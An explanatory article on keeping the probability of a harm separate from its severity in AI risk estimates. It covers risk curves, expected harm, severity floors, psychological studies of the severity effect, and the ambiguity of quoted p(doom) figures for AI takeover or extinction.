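# Keeping the probability of harm separate from its severity in AI risk estimates

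## What are the probability and the severity of a harm?

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with a system, how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do. Its modern methods developed in the chemical and nuclear industries in the 1960s and 1970s. AI companies, governments and researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence, where possible harms range from a chatbot's bad advice to the loss of human control over advanced systems. A risk estimate involves two quantities. The probability of a harm is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the harm will occur within a stated time. Its severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit.

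People use the word "risk" for probability, for severity, or for both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings. One is probability alone, as when a smoker is said to run a 50% risk of dying early from smoking. Another is probability multiplied by a measure of severity, a usage that entered risk analysis with the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power plants. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* lists eleven formal definitions from the social sciences, one of which covers only how serious the consequences could be. The Society for Risk Analysis once set up a committee to agree on a definition. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the committee worked for four years, gave up, and suggested that authors choose their own definition and explain it clearly.

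### Hazard and risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a widely used definition of risk. They began by separating risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk also includes the likelihood that the source causes actual damage. The ocean is a hazard, for example, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a liner. They wrote risk informally as hazard divided by safeguards, so better safeguards reduce the risk but never bring it to zero.

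Knowledge is also a safeguard. A driver who knows about the hole around the corner is in less danger from it than one who does not. Kaplan and Garrick also described a man in Los Angeles who did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Asked whether reaching into the mailbox was risky, he would have said no, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. A probability in this sense describes what a person knows, not their mood or temperament, so two rational people with identical evidence should arrive at the same figure.

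The distinction matters for AI because much of what developers publish concerns hazards. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. A model that can write working attack code is a hazard, and its risk depends on who can use it, what defences they meet and what a successful attack would break. A score on a capability test is therefore only an input to a risk estimate. The same separation applies to more ordinary harms. In an example from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the hazard is a language model whose output is biased against some groups, and the assessor turns it into a risk by adding separate ratings for severity and likelihood.

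### From scenarios to a curve

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, meaning one described way in which harm could come about, p is its probability and x is the damage it would do. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

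Kaplan and Garrick formally define a hazard as a list of scenarios and their damages, without the probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI. The modeller picks plausible scenarios, breaks each into measurable steps that lead from a model's capability to a real harm, and puts a number on every step.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that nobody can list every scenario. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability like any other, partly from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. That evidence is strong after decades of operation, but much weaker for a new AI system. A second objection is that an event that has never happened has no frequency to measure. Kaplan and Garrick answered it with the example of a lottery basket holding coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.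 A person about to draw one blindfolded has a certain confidence that its number will be 632 or lower. If everyone agrees to call that much confidence "probability 0.632", they can use the same scale for a horse race or an accident without precedent.

The triplets can then become a graph. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities, beginning with the worst scenario. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a chapter in an engineering course book, does this for a bridge with five possible outcomes:

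| Scenario | Probability | Loss (€) | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Car accident stops traffic | 0.10 | 50,000 | 0.25 |
| Water scours the foundation and the bridge fails | 0.03 | 300,000 | 0.15 |
| Pavement damage stops traffic | 0.08 | 700,000 | 0.12 |
| Support beams fail | 0.04 | 2,000,000 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom row. The chance of losing at least €2 million is 0.04. Adding the 0.08 for pavement damage gives a 0.12 chance of losing at least €700,000, and so on up to a probability of 1 that the loss is zero or more. Plotted against the losses, these figures form a staircase, and Kaplan and Garrick called a smooth line through it the risk curve. For each size of loss, this curve, also known as an exceedance curve, gives the probability of a loss at least that large. The nuclear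 industry has drawn such curves for numbers of deaths since the 1960s.

### "Probability and consequence"

The usual way to summarize the bridge's risk in one figure is to multiply each loss by its probability and add the results. This sum is called the expected harm, and for the bridge it is €150,000. It is an average, and no outcome in the table costs that amount. More than half of it (€80,000) comes from the 4% chance that the support beams fail, which a reader can't tell from the total alone.

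Kaplan and Garrick thought that defining risk as probability times consequence was misleading, and preferred to say that "risk is probability and consequence". For a single scenario, multiplying the two can make a rare disaster equal to a frequent mishap, though they considered these "clearly not the same thing at all". For several scenarios, it gives only the mean of the risk curve, which shows how likely harm is to reach or exceed each level of severity. They regarded the whole curve as the risk.

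The definition they rejected is still in use. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems after release, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, R = Σ L(ω) p(ω), where L(ω) is the loss from a possible outcome ω and p(ω) is the probability of that outcome. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the expected value a "simple but insufficient" definition. The expected value can be enough for a decision maker who cares about average losses, but not for one who gives extra weight to the extremes.

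Kaplan and Garrick held that even a whole curve is not enough, because it doesn't show how confident the analyst is in it. They imagined carrying out the same plan many times and counting how often each scenario occurred. Nobody has run that experiment, so its result is uncertain, and the analyst should draw a family of curves to show the uncertainty. If a curve is marked 90%, the analyst is 90% confident that losses of a given size or larger occur no more often than that curve shows.

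Suppose two analysts each give a 1% chance that an AI system causes a major accident this year. The first has good data and is sure the true rate is close to 1%. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that such accidents cannot happen and a 10% chance that they happen in one year out of ten, which also averages to 1%. They report the same number, but the extra curves would show how their uncertainty differs. The second analyst would learn a great deal from further testing, and the first very little.

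When the risk curves of two designs cross, one design is worse for small losses and the other for large ones, so the curves alone don't show which is riskier. An analyst can force a ranking by weighting the losses and averaging them. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that this was possible, but only with "a great loss of information".

### Three systems with the same expected harm

Three imaginary AI systems can have the same expected harm but very different exceedance probabilities. System A causes exactly 10 deaths every year. System B has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. System C has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 10 million people, and otherwise kills nobody. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year in every case (1 × 10, 0.01 × 1,000 and 0.000001 × 10,000,000). But the probability of at least 1,000 deaths in a year is zero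 for System A, 1% for System B and one in a million for System C.

| | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least 1 death | Chance of at least 1,000 deaths | Chance of at least 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| System B | 10 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| System C | 10 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The probability of at least 1,000 deaths in a year is zero for A, 1% for B and one in a million for C. After ten years, A will have killed 100 people. B has about a 90% chance of having killed no one, and C will almost certainly have killed no one. Someone who judged the three by their incident reports would shut down A and see no reason to worry about B or C.

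An insurer would also tell them apart. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, points out that for the same expected loss, insurers must hold far more capital when losses vary more. An insurer that collected only enough in premiums to cover A's 10 deaths a year would go bankrupt if it insured C and C's harm occurred.

### Floors, time limits and scales

Which of the three systems is the most dangerous depends on how many deaths an event must cause to count. If any death counts, it is A. If only events with 1,000 or more deaths count, it is B, and if only events with a million or more count, it is C. The severity floor is the smallest harm that counts as "catastrophic" or a similar term. Raising the floor from 1,000 deaths to a million lowers B's probability of catastrophe from 1% to zero, although B itself has not changed. A statement such as "there is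 a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe" therefore means little until the speaker says how severe a harm must be to count as a catastrophe.

The probability also needs a time period. If the years are independent of one another, the chance that B has at least one accident in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For C it is about one in 10,000. A can never kill 1,000 people in one year, but by the hundredth year it has killed 1,000 in total, so the definition of the floor should also specify whether it applies to a single event or to a running total. Because probabilities depend on the period, Paté-Cornell's method computes them per unit of time or per operation. TU Delft's bridge table gives no period, so readers can't tell whether its 4% chance that the beams fail applies to one year or to the life of the bridge.

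British civil servants specify both a scenario and a time period when they estimate the likelihood of a threat to public health. For each threat, the UK government's *Health security risk assessment HSRA 2025 edition* (2025) sets out a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and assessors then judge how likely that scenario is within the next five years. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which covers emergencies in general, takes a similar approach to pandemics. It gives a likelihood of 5–25% for a pandemic that causes symptoms in up to half the population, so a milder outbreak would need a different figure.

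These registers report results on an ordinal scale, whose levels are ranked but need not be evenly spaced. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* scores likelihood from 1 to 5, where 4 means 5–25% and 5 means above 25%. Scenarios with probabilities of 6% and 24% therefore get the same score, but one at 26% gets a higher score. Severity is also grouped into bands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" cyber-attack can mean up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

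Such scores are good for sorting a long list, but arithmetic on them is doubtful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework that multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability into a single number from 1 to 64. But a severity of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2, so a hazard that scores 32 does not necessarily carry twice the risk of one that scores 16.

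### Severity is uncertain too

Each accident in the three systems has a fixed death toll, unlike real accidents. *The Three Facets of Risk* (Yellman, 2000) notes that one hazardous event can lead to many different losses. It adds that analysts often take "severity" to mean the largest possible loss, which can make their conclusions too pessimistic or too optimistic. An attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design might infect a handful of people or start an epidemic. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which discusses this case, treats the size of the loss separately from whether the event occurs and gives the loss its own probability distribution.

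In the simplest version, that distribution is exponential, so small losses are the most common and the chance of exceeding a given size falls by a constant factor with each equal increase in size. If system B still has a 1% chance of an accident each year, but the death toll follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000, the expected harm is still 10 deaths a year. An accident now has only a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of killing 1,000 or more people, so the yearly probability of that outcome drops from 1% to 0.37%. A toll of 5,000 or more, which was impossible before, now has a yearly probability of about 1 in 15,000.

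As losses get larger, their probability falls much more slowly in a heavy-tailed distribution than in an exponential one, so the rare, very large losses in the tail can account for most of the expected harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that losses from AI agents could be heavy-tailed if little is done about the extremes. Its evidence is that the worst single incidents seem to be growing more severe, from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a rising number of wrongful-death lawsuits by 2026. Because the public record is short, this trend supports a warning better than it supports any particular loss distribution.

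Deaths are also only one kind of damage. Kaplan and Garrick allowed x to have several components, such as lives and property, which turns the curve into a surface. One example they gave, from a hearing on transporting spent nuclear fuel by train, was a table that combined the number of people exposed with the dose each received. Kaplan later added that damage can change over time, and he listed people, property, wildlife and reputation among the things that can be damaged.

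Harm to rights may be the hardest component to measure with AI. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act is concerned with harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. A system that wrongly denies thousands of people a benefit may kill no one and cost the state nothing. Banerjee and Raju's loss function L puts all such factors on one scale, so somebody has to decide how many wrongful refusals equal one death, which is a value judgement that data about the system cannot settle.

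### Four ways of stating a risk

Someone who has to report the risk from system B, in its original form with a fixed toll of 1,000, has four forms to choose from:

- A single probability gives the chance of one named outcome, here 1% a year for at least 1,000 deaths.
- An expected harm gives the average loss, 10 deaths a year, the same as for A and C.
- A threshold sets a limit: if the limit is a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths, B fails while A and C pass.
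- A full distribution of losses gives the probability of every possible toll, and a reader who has it can work out the other three.

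## Does the severity of an outcome change how likely people judge it?

All four ways of stating a risk assume that someone judged how likely the harm was without regard to how bad it would be. So does standard decision theory, in which people estimate probability and value separately before combining them. If severity pushes up the estimated probability, the expected harm counts severity twice. An assessor who raised system B's 1% chance of an accident to 2% because 1,000 lives were at stake would report an expected harm of 20 deaths a year instead of 10. Psychologists have found such shifts in many experiments and call them the severity effect. The effect is often small, and it doesn't appear in some settings. Researchers disagree about whether it is a mistake.

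### Words for probability

Much of the evidence concerns words such as "likely" and "possible", to which people assign very different numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies in which people assigned numbers to such terms, with 145 terms in total. "Rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" 84%, with wide variation between and within studies.

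Some of the variation comes from the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. People read "likely" as a higher number when it describes rain in London than in Cairo. Severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, so a low base rate can hide any effect of severity. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, tried to separate the effects of base rate and severity and concluded that both matter. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, gave an example from that work. Most people attached a higher number to "a slight chance" of gastric disturbances than to "a slight chance" of skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought themselves equally prone to both gave skin cancer the higher number.

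Harris (2009) took a less favourable view of the same results in the doctoral thesis *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*. Severity reliably raised the estimates in only four of the medical scenarios, which Weber and Hilton had borrowed from an earlier study. Two of the four, a flu shot with a chance of life-threatening side effects and a wart that might grow back, differ in much more than severity.

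Harris and Adam Corner controlled for the base rate in three studies published in 2011 by keeping the event the same and changing only its consequences. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Readers gave a numerical probability for a rise in sea level described as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Their estimates were higher when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected the island.

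### Poisoned apples and falling bombs

The experiments in Harris's thesis did not use probability words. In the first, online volunteers looked at a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing a tree in an apple orchard, with yellow cells marking trees that had bad apples. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there, while the other read only that the bad apples were sour. Both groups saw the same three grids, in which yellow cells made up under 5%, half or over 90% of the cells. They then estimated the chance that the daughter would pick a bad apple.

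Among the 73 people whose answers Harris kept, the poison group gave higher estimates than the sour-apple group for all three grids. Severity accounted for about 9% of the variation between people. In two larger repeats, with 100 and 227 people, it accounted for 4% and 2%. People were also inaccurate when the outcome was mild. The sour-apple group's average estimate was 13% for the grid with under 5% yellow cells.

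Harris then changed the story. A plane short of fuel had to drop its bomb somewhere inside a marked circle, which contained part of a river and part of either a crowded city or some empty fields. Severity made no difference to people's probability estimates in two studies, with 61 and 110 people. Harris suspected that control explained the change in results, because the farmer could still keep the child out of the orchard, but the bomb was going to fall whatever anyone estimated.

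To test this, Harris gave 192 people the poisoned-apple story with one of two endings. In one, the farmer had run out of ways to protect the child. In the other, the farmer wanted the estimate to help decide whether to put up an electric fence. The second ending led to higher estimates. In a final study, 205 people judged where debris from air force training flights would land. They gave higher estimates for a town than for wasteland when the air force had asked for the estimate and could still train elsewhere, but not when it had no other airspace.

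The last study offers weaker support than it seems to, because the direct test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not statistically significant, and Harris relied on comparisons planned in advance. The journal version, *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009), covers five of the seven studies and leaves out the two bomber studies that found no effect.

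### Weather forecasters

Professional forecasters are a closer match for people who assess AI risks. Liefgreen and colleagues recruited 363 forecasters and other weather professionals in Southeast Asia for two studies. Each participant read the numerical likelihood of an impact, such as flood damage, and issued a warning by choosing a cell in a risk matrix with four levels each of likelihood and severity. Severity had its own axis, so participants didn't need to exaggerate the likelihood to show that an impact was severe. Many still chose a higher likelihood level for a severe impact than for a minor one with the same stated probability.

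| Country | Severity effect in the pilot study | Severity effect in the main study | Participants in the main study | Share of them who rated severe impacts as more likely overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | No | Yes | 84 | 61% |
| Malaysia | Not included | No | 23 | 52% |
| Philippines | Yes | No | 32 | 47% |
| Vietnam | Not included | Yes | 74 | 79% |

The effect appeared in the Philippines but not Indonesia in the pilot, and in Indonesia but not the Philippines in the main study. The researchers suggest that the Malaysian and Filipino participants may have shown no effect in the main study because the survey was not in their first language, but this doesn't explain why the Filipino group showed one in the pilot. In every country in both studies, the more severe a participant rated an impact, the more likely they rated it, though this is a weaker result.

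The effect was as large among participants who knew this type of forecasting and had used risk matrices before as among those who had not. When the researchers asked participants to choose between a warning that raised the likelihood level for a severe impact and one that did not, only 17% to 32% in each country chose the raised one. These stated preferences had almost no correlation (0.03) with what participants had done earlier. Most seem to have been unaware that they raised the likelihood for severe impacts, though the researchers caution that they had not designed the study to measure awareness.

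An outdated forecast also affected judgments in Indonesia and Vietnam. Participants judged the same event, one day away, to be more likely if the forecast two days earlier had been for a severe impact. This may be reasonable, since the earlier forecast could still be informative.

### From one person to the next

Liefgreen and colleagues also asked the participants to turn warnings back into numbers. Overall, participants gave higher numbers to warnings of severe impacts, even though the likelihood level was the same. They had pushed the likelihood up when writing warnings, and they did not correct for other people doing the same. A risk estimate could therefore rise once when somebody puts it into words and again when somebody else reads it.

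Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024), in *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, tested whether such increases add up. In four studies, each participant took an earlier participant's answer and translated it from a word into a number or from a number into a word, along chains of five to seven stages. The probabilities rose from stage to stage for severe, mild and pleasant outcomes, so severity alone can't be the cause. The researchers named this rise the probability escalation effect. They favor the explanation that a statement about an event, even an unlikely one, draws attention to the event happening.

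In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, people passed messages about a risk along a chain. The messages gradually lost detail, while perceptions of the risk grew stronger. Similarly, a 5% estimate could rise as it passes from a technical report to an executive summary and then to a newspaper, without anyone meaning to exaggerate.

### Mistake, precaution or tact?

Weber and Hilton originally proposed a "worry effect", in which a grave outcome draws people's attention to higher probabilities. That would make the severity effect a bias. Weber later argued that people are responding to the harm a wrong estimate could do. Someone who underestimates a slight chance of skin cancer may skip check-ups that would have saved their life, while overestimating it would lose them only a little time and sleep. Statisticians call this an asymmetric loss function, in which errors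 in one direction do more harm than errors of the same size in the other.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability of a flood is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%. If overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally harmful, the best single figure to report is 20%. If underestimates do three times as much harm, the figure with the lowest expected harm is 25%, because the true value then has a three-in-four chance of lying below it. The adjustment is smaller when the forecaster is less uncertain, so with a range of 19% to 21% the figure would rise only to 20.5%.

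Weber found the same pattern in judgements that involve no probabilities. In one example, a mechanic values an old Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. Giving the mechanic's figure a weight of 0.7 produces an average of $2,150. A model from earlier research then shifts this average by a fraction β of the gap between the two figures:

estimate = 0.7 × 2,300 + 0.3 × 1,800 + β × (2,300 − 1,800)

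Suppose a buyer and a seller have the same evidence about the same car. The buyer fears paying too much, so β might be −0.25, which gives $2,025. The seller fears asking too little, so β might be +0.25, which gives $2,275.

Another explanation is that listeners think the speaker is softening bad news. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 people in France to imagine a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" become deaf and that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia. The two conditions were about equally common in France. On average, people said that the probability that best fitted "possibly" was 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia. When asked why the doctor had used the word, 60% thought that the doctor was breaking bad news tactfully in the case of deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought that the doctor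 was simply unsure in both cases, the severity effect disappeared, and the averages were 56% for deafness and 57% for insomnia.

Tact therefore explains much of how patients interpret what their doctors say. But participants chose their own interpretation, so some may have inferred tact because they already thought the probability was high. Tact also cannot explain the orchard results, because people there estimated the proportion of yellow cells in a picture and had no speaker's words to interpret.

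The orchard experiments are the best evidence on whether people raise their estimates of severe outcomes because of worry or because of the damage an error would do. People tend to feel more fear when they have no control, so worry should have raised estimates most when the farmer could do nothing. Harris found the reverse. The second explanation predicts this, because an underestimate does no damage when nobody can act on it, but it fits other findings less well. Weber expected attractive outcomes to raise estimates too, since underestimating a good chance means missing it, but Harris found no such effect in four studies. Mild and pleasant outcomes also escalated along communication chains, which suggests that attention is a separate cause.

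Liefgreen and colleagues also suggest that words may describe a probability relative to what is normal. A 40% chance may count as "likely" for an event that usually happens 20% of the time, but "unlikely" for one that usually happens 60% of the time. Severe weather is rare, so a forecaster who picks a higher probability category for it may be comparing its chance with its usual rate without readers knowing.

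Even if inflating the likelihood is reasonable when one error does more harm than the other, a risk report is a poor place to do it. Liefgreen and colleagues point out that people who receive a warning have different thresholds for acting, so an inflated likelihood helps some and harms others. With separate figures for probability and severity, each reader can apply their own threshold. The researchers add that perfectly calibrated forecasts are probably unattainable, and that it is rational for an unsure forecaster to lean towards the safer error. A forecaster could do that openly by publishing the 10–30% range and recommending precautions.

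This works only if people know they are making the adjustment. Harris cites an experiment in which buyers and sellers bargained over a used truck and privately guessed each other's price limits. Their guesses leaned in their own favour, even though their opponents never saw the guesses. When opponents revealed their real limits, some participants concluded that they were lying. The consequences of an error seem to have changed what these people believed as well as what they reported.

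### Probability neglect

Strong feelings about an outcome can also make people hardly consider its probability when they decide what to do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this probability neglect. Someone may know that a terrorist attack is very unlikely and still demand the protection that would suit a likely one. A more accurate estimate would not change that person's mind.

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed that people respond less to changes in probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In one experiment, which used hypothetical payments, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, roughly in line with the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. Other people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a short, painful electric shock. Their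 median was $7 for a 1% chance and only $10 for a 99% chance.

Another experiment in the paper used attractive outcomes, but its result failed to replicate. Most people in the original preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* page, part of an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate this, by the Many Labs 2 project in 2018, and records it as a failure. The difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and in the opposite direction from the original. Many Labs 2 did not test the electric shock finding, which is the most relevant to disasters.

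Hsee and Rottenstreich also argued that strong feelings make people less sensitive to how much of something is at stake, and this claim has replicated a little better. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* page lists a 2021 replication with mixed results, which found the predicted difference between music books and cash, but at about half the original effect size. If this insensitivity extends to disasters, a reader who is frightened enough might treat a thousand deaths and a million deaths much alike, and so neglect severity as well as probability.

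### How far this carries over to AI

None of these experiments asked people about AI, so applying them to AI risk is an inference. It is a fairly strong one for the severity effect, because the potential harms are grave and people can still act to prevent them, which was the condition that mattered in the orchard experiment. Most of the scenarios also have no track record that would establish a probability. Liefgreen and colleagues gave their forecasters exact figures and expected severity to have more influence without them. Some AI companies describe risk in words such as "low" or "high", so severity could affect both which words they choose and how readers interpret them.

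The direction of the effect is less certain. Liefgreen and colleagues note that a red weather warning is expensive and disruptive, which may tempt forecasters to understate the likelihood when they would have to issue one. An AI developer whose own "high" rating would delay a product has a similar reason to understate the probability of harm, while an outside adviser who expects blame for missing a catastrophe has a reason to overstate it. The two could report different probabilities from the same evidence because they face different consequences for being wrong.

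The size of the shift is also unknown for the very low probabilities that matter most in catastrophes. Adding two percentage points to a 50% estimate changes little, but adding them to a 0.1% estimate makes it 21 times as large. The lowest probability in the orchard experiment was just under 5%, so its results can't show whether people faced with a one-in-a-million risk would add a fixed amount to their estimate, multiply the estimate, or ignore the risk.

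AI systems now pass on much of this information, and they may distort it in another way. *Lost Before Translation* followed texts through chains of AI systems that summarized and relayed them. Texts that began with very different degrees of certainty drifted towards moderate confidence and lost their hedges and attributions. Relaying a risk statement this way could make a very unlikely harm sound more likely than the author meant, and a very likely one sound less likely.

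## What does a single probability of "doom" tell us?

The most quoted estimates of AI risk are single probabilities with no separate figure for severity. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, however that person defines one. The programmer Tim Tyler probably coined the term in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, it began as an inside joke and became widely known in 2023, after AI researchers signed an open letter about the technology's dangers. A post by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the term back in the news in September 2026. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him as writing that "AI could kill all humans" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

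Hubinger named an outcome and a deadline, but many people who give a p(doom) name neither. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. People use the term for at least five outcomes:

- Extinction, in which every human dies.
- A very large death toll, such as the death of most people, with some survivors.
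- The collapse of civilization, from which the survivors might or might not recover.
- Permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but no longer control their future.
- The loss of most of the future's value, which need not involve any deaths.

One person can assign different probabilities to different outcomes called "doom". *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists a set of such figures that Paul Christiano, later head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, published in 2023. In these figures, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

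| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over, either soon or further in the future | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

The outcomes overlap. The 46% includes the 22% for a takeover and another 9% for mass death without one. The remaining 15% is for futures that go permanently wrong in some other way. If Christiano had been asked only for a p(doom), he could have answered 20%, 22% or 46%, and he appears on public lists at 50%. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a range of 5% to 50%, depending on the definition of doom.

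Other speakers state which outcome their figure covers. *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book that predicts extinction, gives a p(doom) of 2.6% for misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". It gives about 8% for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, gave 10–20% on CNN in August 2026 and called all such figures wild guesses. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes a more recent BBC interview in which Hinton thought 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

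Definitions also get lost when journalists repeat the numbers. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. Scribner reports the same range as Amodei's estimate for "a catastrophic outcome", which is broader. Shendruk also restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts the period from ten years to about four.

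### Two people who both say 10%

Suppose Ruth and Karl each have a p(doom) of 10%. Ruth means extinction, which would kill about 8 billion people. Karl means a disaster that would kill about 2 million. Their expected deaths are:

Ruth: 0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,000

Karl: 0.10 × 2,000,000 = 200,000

Ruth expects 4,000 times as many deaths as Karl. Their probabilities are equal, so the whole difference comes from severity, which neither of them mentioned. Ruth would have to lower her probability from 10% to 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000, to expect as few deaths as Karl. Karl would still expect fewer deaths than Ruth even if he thought the smaller disaster was certain.

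The severity is in the definition of the event. If doom means a loss at or above some floor, then p(doom) is the height of the exceedance curve at that floor:

p(doom) = P(loss ≥ severity floor)

Ruth's floor is 8 billion deaths. If Karl means any disaster that kills at least 2 million people, Karl's floor is 2 million, and the two estimates are points on different parts of the curve. Ruth must then give at least a 10% chance to 2 million or more deaths, because extinction would also kill that many. Karl can give extinction at most a 10% chance, and probably gives it much less. Although they seem to agree, Ruth is therefore at least as pessimistic as Karl about every death toll from 2 million to 8 billion.

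A p(doom) estimate also leaves out any harm less severe than its definition of doom. If doom means extinction, someone who expected AI to kill 99.999% of humanity, leaving 80,000 people alive, could honestly report a p(doom) of zero.

The confusion can also make people seem to disagree about how likely an outcome is when they actually disagree about how bad it would be. In a comment on King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a reader imagines a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both think that AI will very probably disempower humanity without killing everyone. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says 5%, meaning extinction, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is unlikely, when he thinks it is 95% likely and accepts it in exchange for having AI.

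People who give the same probability of doom may have fears that call for different policies. In Barnard's *taboo p doom*, one person fears that AI will kill humans for the atoms in their bodies. Another fears a slow loss of control in which nobody dies and everyone may live well, but humanity misses almost all of the value it could have achieved. Measures that would stop the killing might do nothing about the loss of control.

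### When is a catastrophe "existential"?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept probability out of the definition. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Only scope and intensity form the grid that sorts risks into types:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
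| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A risk belongs in the bottom right cell of Bostrom's grid because of what would happen, whether its chance is one in ten or one in ten million. Bostrom wrote that probability could be "superimposed" on the grid, and that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is likely and if people's actions can change its probability. A p(doom) can be read as the probability missing from that cell.

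The cell is broad, however. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes existential risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity", and the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. People could survive a catastrophe that meets either definition. A commenter on Barnard's post blamed this broad concept for the confusion over p(doom). According to the commenter, earlier arguments about AI implied that loss of control would almost certainly end in extinction, so a category in between seemed unnecessary, but it now looked plausible that AI systems could take control and spare humanity.

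*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most of the future's expected value. This value is an average, like expected harm, but of how good each possible future would be.

Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of a flourishing future worth 100 units and a 20% chance of one worth nothing. The expected value is 80. If an event lowers the chance of flourishing to 30%, the expected value falls to 30, a loss of 62.5%. Under a definition based on lost expected value, the event is an existential catastrophe even if it kills nobody, and even though humanity still has a 30% chance of flourishing. Severity then depends on probabilities. A 10% p(doom) on this definition is the chance of an event that badly damages humanity's prospects, not the chance that the future goes badly.

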